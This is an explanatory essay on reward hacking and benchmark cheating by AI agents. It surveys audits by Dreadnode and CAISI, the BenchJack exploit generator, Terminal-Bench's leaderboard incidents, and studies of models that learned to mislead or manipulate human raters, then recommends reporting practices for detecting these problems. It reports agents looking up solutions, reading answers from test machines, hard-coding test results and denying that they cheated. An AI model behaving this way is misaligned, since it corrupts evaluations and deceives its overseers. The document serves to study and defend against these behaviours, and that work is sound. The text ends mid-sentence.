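Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks. They work at Dreadnode, which sells an AI security platform, and they used the company's software for the tests. Each model attempted every task three times, once with no rule against cheating, once with a simple rule against it, and once with a detailed list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant failure. One model's run with the simple rule was invalid, so the results for that condition cover 21 models.

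| Instruction | Tasks passed | Passes with signs of cheating | Clean passes, as a share of all attempts | Attempts with any sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Rule | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Detailed list and warning | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% | 8.5% |

The other audit is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Hamin and Edelman report that models passed by cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and they describe this as a lower bound.

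Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failures. Dreadnode's 78 cases are 15.4% of all attempts, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure, so the different denominators explain only a small part of the gap.

The audits also counted different things. CAISI counted a case only if the model had succeeded because of the shortcut, and people checked each case. It found only four, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Dreadnode counted any pass with a sign of cheating, such as a web search for the competition's name together with "writeup", or an attempt to read the flag from the test machine. A pass would still count if the model searched, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle by itself. CAISI saw far more attempted shortcuts than successful ones. For example, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, but no guess was right.

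The two studies also used different models and tools. CAISI used old logs from 11 models, none newer than GPT-5, and only the two models already mentioned succeeded in this way. These agents could reach the internet only through general programming tools. Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them dedicated tools for searching and reading web pages. Without a rule, 161 of the 167 attempts with signs of cheating involved the web. Kouremetis and colleagues add that their first condition deliberately left out instructions that discourage cheating, which other evaluations may include by default.

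They also cite an earlier audit called Meerkat, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench attempts, or 3.4%. Both this figure and the 37.1% are shares of successful attempts, so the remaining tenfold difference must come from the models, tools, rules and definitions. Dreadnode's own experiment varied the rules alone, and going from no rule to the strictest one reduced cheated passes from 78 to 11. No one has varied the other factors one at a time.

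The models in the first condition had web tools and no instruction against using them to find solutions. NIST's *Background* explains that CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure, not by what the model understood, so a score can be invalid even if the model broke no rule. But a 37.1% rate under this definition is weak evidence about how often models knowingly disobey. The researchers found only eight cases in which a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

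The results of Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that cheating inflated scores by much less than the fivefold maximum they report. That figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks without a rule against cheating, only two of them cleanly. With the simple rule, it passed nine cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without a rule, eight of them cleanly, and 20 cleanly with it. Both models had used shortcuts on tasks that they could often solve properly. Across all models, the pass rate without a rule was 41.5%, compared with 34% to 36% for clean passes with one. The real inflation was therefore probably nearer 6 or 7 points than the 15 points calculated from the runs without a rule alone.

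Each model attempted each task only once under each instruction, and chance alone could change the result by about four of the 23 tasks. The paper therefore treats small increases in cheating after a warning as noise, but a shorter version on the company's website (Kouremetis, 2026) presents four of these increases as evidence that the warnings backfired. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the tested models and had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. A pattern-matching program and a human reviewer checked its verdicts, which reduces the risk of favouritism.

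Under the strictest instruction, attempts to cheat using the web fell from 161 to 25, while attempts to find answers on the test machine rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning encourages models to take shortcuts. Their experiment can't test this because it doesn't compare models before and after such training.

Estimates of cheating also vary widely in coding. In CAISI's logs for SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro, models passed by looking up newer code in only 0.1% of cases, whereas Cursor's figure was 63% of successes. Kouremetis and colleagues cite another estimate for Claude Opus on SWE-bench Pro, that 18% to 25% of passes came from searching the project's history. A cheating rate therefore describes a particular model with particular tools and instructions, and can't simply be applied to someone else's results.

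### Flaws that nobody has necessarily used

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's harness, list its flaws and build a program that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them.

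These numbers show what an attacker could do, but not how many published scores are false, because BenchJack built its exploits on purpose and the team didn't examine other people's submissions. The count of 219 also doesn't measure severity, since most flaws affected either a single task or an entire benchmark, and one benchmark-wide flaw can be enough for a perfect score.

The audit separates cheating by models from cheating by submitters. BenchJack had to run each benchmark in the official way with an ordinary agent, using only information and actions available to a model during the test. Wang, Li and colleagues excluded agents altered in advance, which they regard as cheating by the submitter. They therefore count only exploits that a model could in principle find by itself, though an ordinary model might never look for them.

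They also mention a model that did use such a flaw. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers had claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. If it had failed all of those tasks without copying, it would have scored about 61%. Opus 4.8 could solve most of the tasks for which it had copied fixes, so IQuest-Coder-V1's score without copying may be well above 61%.

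BenchJack can also help repair a benchmark. A second agent patches the flaws, BenchJack attacks again, and the cycle repeats. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, three rounds reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10%, and on two of them to zero. On benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, patches stopped the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones. In the riskiest designs, the agent being tested and the grader run in the same environment, and the only lasting fix is to separate them.

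## Numbers that would expose a gamed reward

Catching a cheating agent often requires reading a transcript, but many other inflated results would be visible in the results table if papers reported a few more numbers there. Researchers have proposed several such additions, which help readers spot different causes of overstatement. Some require only an extra word in a column heading, and others require thousands of hours of computing.

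### Marking the reward and adding an independent measure

The easiest proposal is to mark the optimized reward wherever it appears in a table. The mark should go on every score that influenced the system, including one that only filtered the training data or decided which version to publish. This makes metric interference obvious. If every column that improved has a mark, the table contains no independent evidence of better quality. The mark doesn't show how large the inflation is, and even a correction such as MINTADJUST can only estimate it.

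Papers also need to report at least one independent measure, and to describe it and the reward clearly enough to show how they are related. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) trained image generators with a reward from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real images from generated ones. One generator's FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 9.38 to 2.62 (lower is better). Scores from human-preference models also improved, although the generators weren't trained on them. FID is more a related metric than an independent one here, because it and the discriminator both measure how much generated images resemble real ones. The preference models learned from people's choices, so their higher scores are stronger evidence that the images improved.

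A gap between the reward and an independent test is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) improved an agent's written instructions instead of training the model. The best version raised the reward by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose it, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. They concluded that most of the gap came from picking the best of a few candidates on a small, noisy set of tasks. Nearly half of the winning instructions consisted of answers to training questions, which suggested memorization, but those answers earned no extra reward, even on the questions they came from.

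Lumer and colleagues also define a "gaming gap", the gain on the score being optimized minus the gain on new tasks under one fixed grader. The gap is worth reporting, but its name is misleading because picking a version that scored well by chance also widens it. A fair test can also take more agent runs than the optimization. The search for better instructions took 240 runs, while testing the old and new versions on 500 tasks took 1,000.

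### Judges from several model families

If human ratings are too expensive, researchers can use LLM judges from several developers to help detect a model that exploits one judge's quirks. In the study by Lumer and colleagues, the judges, the agent, and the model that rewrote the agent's instructions all came from OpenAI, so shared biases could have explained the gain. The gain persisted under a judge from another model family.

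Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different errors. Suppose three judges each get 20% of comparisons wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all get the same comparisons wrong, perhaps because they all favor longer answers, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

LLM judges are also least reliable when the compared models perform similarly, which is when papers need them most, because a new method usually beats its rival by a small margin. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found in *The Progress Illusion* that judges' scores correlate poorly with human judgments in such comparisons. A panel of judges is therefore better at detecting a collapse in quality than at deciding which of two similar models is better.

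Authors can measure some of this unreliability. *Judge Reliability Harness* is open-source software that edits answers and has the judge score them again. The score should stay the same if an edit preserves the meaning and change if it doesn't. *Do Image–Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) applied a similar test to metrics for how well images and texts match. Harmless edits moved scores by about 6–9% on average, and when two systems were only 0.7% apart, the edits reversed their order in up to 37% of cases. If authors reported the effect of harmless edits beside their results, readers would know which leads are too small to trust.

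### Quality during training and at equal length

A team can reveal over-optimization by scoring several saved versions of its model on both the reward and an independent measure, and plotting the two scores over the course of training. The plot shows whether quality peaked before training ended. Each extra version adds to the cost, so a team that uses human raters might test only versions from the start, middle and end. If the team publishes the version that scored best on the independent measure, it needs a new test on fresh prompts because it has used that measure for selection.

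Some teams plot scores against KL divergence instead of training steps. Gao and colleagues showed in a 2022 experiment that such a plot needs a curve for quality as well as one for reward.

*ODIN* (2024) uses answer length for the horizontal axis, because longer answers are a common result of reward hacking in chat models. An LLM judge compares the trained model's answers with the starting model's, and the win score is

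50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons.

A model with 200 wins, 100 losses and 100 ties has a win score of 75. Its win rate, the more familiar measure, would be 62.5% with each tie counted as half a win. The win score therefore makes the model's lead over an even 50 look twice as large.

The team trained many models with each method, using different settings, and plotted each model's win score against its average answer length. It then compared the best score each method reached at each length. A better method scores higher at the same length, while a method that only makes answers longer moves to the right on the plot.

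These experiments also show why a single run per method can be misleading. Changing one setting of PPO, a common training algorithm, moved the upper edge by about 2.5 points. A stronger KL penalty kept answers from growing too long but also lowered the win score, because the model stayed closer to its starting point.

*ODIN* also introduces a reward model with two outputs, one trained to track length and the other to predict preference with as little correlation to length as possible. Training then uses only the second output as the reward. At a given response length, the best runs with this method scored higher than the best runs with ordinary reward models, even though the team had tried more settings for the ordinary ones.

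Comparing scores at equal length doesn't expose flattery or confident errors, because neither requires a longer answer. It also takes dozens of training runs. Each method should get the same number of runs, because the comparison uses the best score at each length, and more runs give a method more chances at a lucky result. The regression that AlpacaEval uses to correct for length takes much less compute because it works with one model's existing answers.

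### Equal budgets for the starting model

Tu and colleagues make the most detailed case for equal budgets in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They argue that this kind of training brings real progress, but that unfair comparisons, leaked test questions and unreported side effects often exaggerate it. To test published results, they ran 39 models on six mathematics benchmarks with the same answer checker and family of prompts, and averaged the scores from 32 separate attempts at each question.

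One paper compares 14 published scores of trained models with its own scores for them. The published score was higher in eight cases and lower in six. The average difference was 2.2 points overall, but on AIME 2024 the seven published scores averaged 5.2 points higher than the paper's own.

This comparison includes only trained models, so it doesn't show how much training helped. But the paper's full results also cover the starting models, so readers can calculate the gains.

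| Trained model | AIME 2024, published | AIME 2024, rerun | Starting model, rerun | Gain in rerun, AIME 2024 | Gain in rerun, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (1.5B) | 46.70 | 30.94 | 31.15 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| STILL-3 (1.5B) | 39.33 | 31.46 | 31.15 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 43.10 | 38.54 | 31.15 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v1 (1.5B) | 48.13 | 45.62 | 31.15 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
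| Polaris (7B) | 72.60 | 66.46 | 53.23 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 78.60 | 77.29 | 67.81 | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| DAPO (32B) | 50.00 | 51.56 | 15.62 | 35.9 | 27.8 |

Two gains vanish and five remain substantial, including on the newer questions from 2025. This is more favourable than the paper's summary, which says that several well-known gaps "shrink or vanish". The STILL-3 result also shows that a careful rerun doesn't settle the size of a gain, since Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured a gain of 6.0 points for the same model on the same test.

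Tu and colleagues partly attribute the lower rerun scores of STILL-3 and Polaris to the number of attempts, but this seems wrong. The original papers averaged over 64 and 32 attempts, and averaging makes a score more precise without raising it. A score rises with the number of attempts only if it counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds. Differences in prompts, temperature or length limits are more likely causes. None of the 14 published scores appears to use that scoring rule, so these reruns don't test the unequal budgets that Tu and colleagues warn about.

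The proposed remedy is still a good one. Authors would plot the share of problems solved against the number of attempts, k, for both the starting and the trained model. Suppose the starting model has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the trained model leads 50% to 20%, but with eight it trails 50% to 83%. A paper could report whichever result supports its claim, but the full curves show that training made the model more reliable on some problems and worse on others.

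Two models given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computing. On AIME 2024, the median answer was 1,165 tokens long for DAPO's starting model and 6,627 for DAPO, almost six times as long. Papers should therefore report answer length too.

Prompts also need equal care, but better scoring may matter more than finding the ideal prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that models' scores and rankings changed much less between prompts when an LLM judge checked the answers, so much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts may come from software that misreads answers.

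The reruns took about 3,500 hours on H100 processors, or roughly 90 hours per model. A large company can easily afford this, but it could be a serious expense for a university group.

### Leaked questions and side effects

Tu and colleagues looked for contamination with the partial-question test that Wu, Zhang and colleagues had applied to Qwen, and found the same pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58.0% of MATH-500 questions when given only the first 80% of each, but none from AIME 2025. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage in the same test on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, which suggests that Qwen isn't just unusually good at completing questions.

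The check is easy to run, but its results need careful interpretation. A good mathematician can sometimes guess the missing fifth of a question. The zero on AIME 2025 is also weak evidence, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 6.6% of those questions even when given them in full. Word-for-word completion is stronger evidence of a leak. Neither check shows how much of a gain came from contamination, since the starting model had been trained on the same material.

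Reporting side effects can reveal losses hidden by a gain in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions, gets 300 right and declines the rest. After training, it answers all 1,000 and still gets 300 of the original 600 right, plus 80 of the other 400. Accuracy across all 1,000 questions has risen from 30% to 38%, but wrong answers have risen from 300 to 620. To show this, Tu and colleagues report how often models decline and how accurate they are on the questions that both models tried.

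Some papers also measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
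|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| After imitating a reasoning model | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trained with reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Tu and colleagues describe lost caution and overconfidence as part of a "tax" that comes with reinforcement learning. Their table is a good argument for reporting these numbers, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning usually makes calibration worse. In the Qwen models, nearly all the loss of caution appeared after imitation training. DeepSeek-R1 declined far fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was also more accurate and better calibrated.

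For image generators, authors should also report diversity, which scores for single images miss. FID helps here because it compares whole sets of images.

The protocol that Tu and colleagues recommend has five reporting rules:

- give both models the same number of attempts and plot the full curve;
- use at least three seeds and report 95% confidence intervals;
- report calibration and how often the model declines to answer;
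- test any LLM judge with altered prompts and formats;
- screen for contamination and include a test set that is unlikely to have leaked.

The protocol's three seeds are too few to detect small gains on small benchmarks, but its other rules cover most causes of overstatement. Its largest gap is that it doesn't require authors to mark the optimized reward. This matters less for final answers in mathematics than for chat or images.

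For training, the protocol also recommends using a reward with separate parts for correctness, support from sources and suitable refusals, and stopping when calibration gets worse even if the reward is still rising. As evidence, Tu and colleagues cite other teams' methods that use similar ideas.

The paper makes a narrower claim in its 2026 version than in its 2025 abstract. The abstract emphasizes gaps that shrink or vanish. The 2026 version, in replies to critics, accepts that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities under some conditions, such as very long training, and says the paper objects to how researchers measure them. The rerun scores fit the narrower claim better.

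### Stress tests for the evaluator

All these proposals depend on authors reporting honestly and fully. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a test that could also help an outside reviewer. The test edits a model's output in ways that shouldn't affect its quality, such as changing the formatting, and measures how much the evaluator's score changes. A separate audit confirms that the edits kept the meaning. If the score depends heavily on features like formatting and not on content, the output probably earned it by gaming the evaluator.

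The January 2026 revision reports results on 1,200 human-labeled language model outputs. About a quarter of the outputs the test flagged were not gamed (74.2% precision), and it missed about a fifth of the gamed ones (78.6% recall).

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common gaming is, so a reviewer can't assume it will be three quarters elsewhere. If half of the labeled outputs were gamed, these figures imply that the test flags 27% of ungamed outputs. Suppose a paper's model games the evaluator in 10 of 100 outputs. The test would flag about 8 of those 10 and 25 of the other 90, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. If instead 30% of the labeled outputs were gamed, the test would flag 12% of ungamed outputs, and a little over 40% of its flags on the same model would be right.

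The test is more useful for comparing two models. With a 27% false alarm rate, it would flag 27% of outputs from a starting model that never games the evaluator, and 38% from a trained model that games it a fifth of the time. With 1,000 outputs from each, chance is very unlikely to produce that difference. This assumes that both models have the same false alarm rate, but training could change it. A reviewer could reasonably ask authors to explain such a difference, but shouldn't treat a single flagged output as proof of gaming.

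The stress test's figures for games and simulated robots are less trustworthy. The revision reports that the test achieved 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes. The July 2025 version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports the same figures for the same number of episodes, but for a different method that combined six detectors. Both versions also report that their remedies reduced hacking by 54.6%. It's therefore unclear whether anyone measured the stress test on those episodes. The language-model results are new in the revision, so this problem doesn't affect them directly, but they need independent replication.

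### One translation table, printed twice

The English-to-Chinese experiment by Pombal and colleagues shows what some of these rules would change. One system wrote 20 translations of each text and kept the one that COMET favoured. A paper on such a system might print this table:

| System | COMET | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.22 | 87.27 |
| New method | 88.38 | 87.95 |

The new method wins on both metrics, and xCOMET appears to confirm the result. With the optimized scores in bold and the other details added, the table would look like this:

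| Measure | How it works | Baseline | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per text | – | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| COMET | Neural, trained on human ratings | 87.22 | **88.38** | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | Neural, trained on human ratings | 72.89 | 72.55 | **74.33** |
| xCOMET | Neural, trained on human ratings | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| chrF | Counts matching characters | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
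| BLEU | Counts matching words | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |
| Human rating | Independent if raters are careful | – | – | – |

In the longer table, COMET and BLEURT each favour the system that used that metric to choose. xCOMET rises in both cases, but it resembles the other two and may share their errors. The two metrics that count matches fall by several points. The baseline had one candidate per text while the others had 20, so even a real improvement could have come from the extra candidates rather than the method of choosing.

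A reader of the longer table can no longer tell which system is best, though the table doesn't prove that the new method is worse. The empty row shows what is needed to determine which is best. Apart from human ratings, every figure comes from outputs that the researchers already had.

### The case against more metrics

The habit of reporting many measures for language models comes largely from HELM, a 2022 Stanford project. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested 30 models on 16 core tasks. They measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency where possible, covering 87.5% of the combinations of task and measure. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of these tasks, so many models had hardly any tests in common. The team wanted to show the trade-offs between measures and keep accuracy from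 getting all the attention.

HELM compares models that others have built, usually without information about the rewards used to train them. Researchers who train their own model have to report those rewards, because a long list of metrics doesn't by itself show which ones they optimized.

One objection to reporting more metrics is that authors can pick the flattering ones. If a new method changes nothing and a paper tests it on seven unrelated metrics, there is a 16% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement. With 20 metrics, the chance is 40%. Authors can prevent this by naming their main metric before they see the results and reporting all the others.

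An average can also hide a loss. If four scores rise by 2 points and a diversity score falls by 6, the average of the five still rises by 0.4. HELM summarized results with win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins. Win rates avoid combining incompatible units, but they treat small and large leads alike, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the other models' win rates. Papers that report an average should therefore show the individual scores beside it.

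The most serious objection is that many metrics can share the same error. In the best-of-16 example, a second metric that shared part of the reward's error overstated the gain by half. Ten such metrics would each overstate it by half on average, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation. Averaging them would remove the random noise but not the shared error, so one human comparison of 200 pairs could be better evidence than all ten.

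These objections are good reasons to choose a few measures with different weaknesses, but they don't justify reporting only the optimized reward, because readers can't see a trade-off in a single number.

### When the check becomes a target

If every paper has to report the same independent measure, teams will start to optimize it. They have already done this with BLEU and with the LLM judging method in the 2025 translation contest.

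The rule of marking which measures were used as rewards stays useful longer than any particular metric. Once a team trains on last year's independent measure, the paper has to mark it as a reward and report another one. The rule can still fail if authors hide how they used a score. It may also be unclear which scores to mark, since a team that looks at a test score every week and drops the ideas that lower it is slowly optimizing that score. A single check of the finished model doesn't create this problem, so authors should report how many versions they scored on the measure before choosing one.

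A measure can also become less reliable even if no team trains on it. If papers with high scores are more likely to get published and copied, methods that exploit the measure will spread through the field. Marks in individual tables wouldn't reveal this. New questions help against memorized answers, and restricted-access scores help against copied ones, but neither corrects a judge's bias.

An outside evaluator could keep a large pool of private tasks and draw a random sample for each test. A smaller sample exposes fewer tasks but gives a noisier score. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about ten percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about three. Repeated tests gradually expose the pool, so the evaluator has to keep adding tasks, preferably of kinds new to current models.

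## Publishing outputs, transcripts and human judgments

A score records how many answers a grader accepted, but not why it accepted them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Meta, where an AI agent built benchmarks for other agents. In one run, a test model scored 100% on each of the first three versions of a benchmark. Only an LLM judge that read the tasks could tell the versions apart. The first failed all five of the judge's quality criteria, and the third failed two. In another case, the test model could open files containing notes that gave away the answers. It got a perfect score, as it would have if the tasks had been too easy. Low scores are ambiguous too, because a task may be hard or impossible, or its grader may be broken.

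Readers also can't always tell from an agent's final answer how the agent got it. One Terminal-Bench task asks for the moves that a player makes in a video of the text adventure *Zork*. Adams and colleagues point to a transcript in which an agent running on GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the solution. A correct list of moves would look the same whether it came from the video or the website. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

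### Which outputs to print

Papers usually present qualitative evidence as a figure with a few hand-picked outputs. The figure proves that the method can produce those outputs, and little else. If a new method and an older one are equally good, and each wins on half of 100 prompts, that still leaves about 50 prompts to choose four flattering examples from. The figure would look the same if the new method had won on 95 prompts.

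Drawing the examples at random prevents cherry-picking, if the authors state the selection rule. *appendices supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking* prints each model's first sample for the first of 50 scenarios that the researchers had randomly selected for human evaluation. The researchers also shared the scenarios, the programs that check responses for reward hacking, and labelled example responses.

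A few random examples give a fair impression of typical quality but will usually miss a rare exploit. If a model exploits its reward in 5% of outputs, a reader needs to check 59 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the rate is 1%, the reader needs to check 299. A reader who finds no exploits in n random outputs can only rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence.

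Authors should therefore also print the outputs with the highest rewards, because exploits tend to be among them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are exploits and have the ten highest rewards. Reading the top ten would find them all, but a random ten would have only about a 10% chance of including any. The top outputs don't show average quality, so a paper should include both these and a random sample, labeled separately.

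Papers should also report failures, because they show readers where a method breaks down. Sometimes they also show that the grader was wrong, as with many of the images that GenEval had marked as failures. Failed attempts at cheating are worth reporting too, since an agent that tried to cheat on one benchmark may succeed on another.

Ideally, a team releases every output from its evaluation, as Stanford's HELM project did with its prompts and completions. Other researchers can then draw their own samples and rescore the answers with different software. Access to the full outputs would have made many disputes over answer formats in mathematics quick to settle.

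### Saying how the search was done

"We found no reward hacking" means little unless readers know who looked, how many outputs they checked and what they were looking for. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), on training teams of agents, is a good model for the format. Its appendix describes the audit method, the threats considered and the hacks by type, including leaked reference answers, lookup tables and tasks where a constant answer earns a reward.

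A fixed list of known exploits can miss others. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent transcripts and found a recurring exploit that wasn't on its own list: some graders open the agent's submitted file in a way that runs any code hidden inside it. It also found that ordinary logs almost never establish whether an attempted exploit affected the score. A useful record therefore has to include the grader's activity as well as the agent's.

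Researchers can get more reliable counts by planting the exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) leaves material such as leaked solutions or tests where an agent can reach it and records every access, so each flag is a real case. But it counts an agent that finds some other loophole as honest, so its rates are lower bounds.

### Human comparisons

Human judges can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, but a badly run comparison adds little to an automatic score. Judges shouldn't know which system produced which output, and they should see the outputs in random order. The authors shouldn't be judges, because they can often recognize their own method's outputs without a label.

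The necessary sample depends on how large a preference the study should detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

- 47 comparisons if people really prefer the new model 70% of the time;
- 194 if they prefer it 60% of the time;
- 782 if they prefer it 55% of the time.

In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the median human evaluation had 170 samples, which is enough to detect a clear improvement but usually too few to detect a small one.

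Several judgments of the same pair give less information than the same number of independent comparisons when the judges' verdicts are correlated. With m judges per pair and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, the effective number of independent judgments is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If three people judge each of 100 pairs and ρ is 0.5, the 300 judgments give about as much information as 150 independent ones. Adding prompts usually improves the estimate more than adding judges.

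Agreement between judges also needs a correction, because two people who both favour one model will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is the standard one:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, two authors agreed on 78% of examples. Each preferred the trained model about 70% of the time, so if there were no ties, they would have agreed on about 58% by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.47. Low agreement may reflect differing tastes, so it doesn't make a study worthless, but it does mean that a few judges can't represent users in general.

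### When human approval was the reward

Even a blind comparison with outside judges can fail if the model learned to please people like them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and solve programming problems, using rewards meant to stand in for human approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. Some models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and some wrote programs that were harder to read and check.

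Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code behind this result and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they didn't find the effect. The original percentages therefore shouldn't serve as estimates of what ordinary training does.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. A small human study would probably have missed this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Automatic tests and a trial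 with users had given good results, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

For questions with a right answer, researchers can test for this problem by mixing in answers they already know to be right or wrong, and reporting what share of the wrong ones judges accept from the starting model and from the trained one. If the share is higher for the trained model, part of its gain in approval is probably due to persuasion. Judges also need enough time, the source texts and a way to run any programs they assess. Matters of taste have no answer key, so the best check is probably to recruit judges unlike those whose judgments shaped the reward.

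### Terminal-Bench's rules

Terminal-Bench tightened its leaderboard rules in 2026 after several incidents. Submitters must now supply a transcript for every attempt that passed. An LLM judge reads them all, and an attempt scores zero if the model exploited a loophole, such as finding the solution online. If the submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent information about specific tasks, the maintainers remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organization can submit again.

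| Agent | What happened | Submitter's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1 | Changed the time limits on Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Hadn't known that this was cheating | Resubmitted |
| OB-1 | Stored encrypted solutions in the agent's program | Apologized publicly | Removed |
| Pilot | Uploaded each task's tests along with the agent | Called it an accident | Removed, invited to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | Downloaded solutions into its own instruction file | None given | Affected attempts scored zero |

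Readers can spot ForgeCode's shortcut in transcripts because the download appears there. Transcripts may not reveal encrypted solutions, since the agent could seem to write a correct program unaided. Terminal-Bench relies on automatic checks of the setup and reports from its community to catch this kind of tampering.

The rules don't require transcripts of failures, and submitters supply the required transcripts themselves. The maintainers also plan to publish the judge so that teams can check their runs before submitting. This is fair to honest teams, which can also contest a verdict, but it lets others adjust an agent until its runs pass.

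### What developers report

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) goes further than most model announcements. Poolside found all four of its agent benchmarks were open to cheating through leaked project history or web searches. It removed the history, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and used the patched versions for every score. Each score is the average of four runs. Poolside then used an LLM judge to check all the runs, along with manual review, and found no "significant" reward hacking.

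But the report gives no rate, no threshold for significant hacking, and no count of the transcripts people read. Poolside built the judge to detect strategies the company already knew about, and Adams and colleagues, who work there, acknowledge that such judges can't find new ones. So the company also has people and agents read samples continuously, which it has made easier by logging network requests and improving the software for viewing transcripts.

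M.1's reported score on SWE-Bench Pro is 49.2%, well below the roughly 64% that had made Poolside suspicious of a training run. The versions may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of cheating. Comparisons with rival models are also uncertain, because Poolside took most of their scores from announcements by the rival teams, which may have used unpatched benchmarks.

Some developers publish hacking rates in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that the models hard-coded answers to pass tests less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, by an average of 67% and 69% respectively. Such figures come from tasks designed to provoke hacking, so they don't show whether hacking inflated the capability scores elsewhere in the same card. A hacking rate is most useful when it appears with the score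 that hacking might have inflated, but Kouremetis and colleagues note that the card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a pass rate near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating.

### Can models read the transcripts?

Li and colleagues built HackBench to test how well language models find exploits in long transcripts. It contains 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, with a median of 264 commands and more than a million characters. In the median transcript, just one command is part of a hack. A model reads the whole record and lists the commands that it considers hacks. F1 combines precision (here, the share of listed commands that are correct) with recall (the share of hacking commands found):

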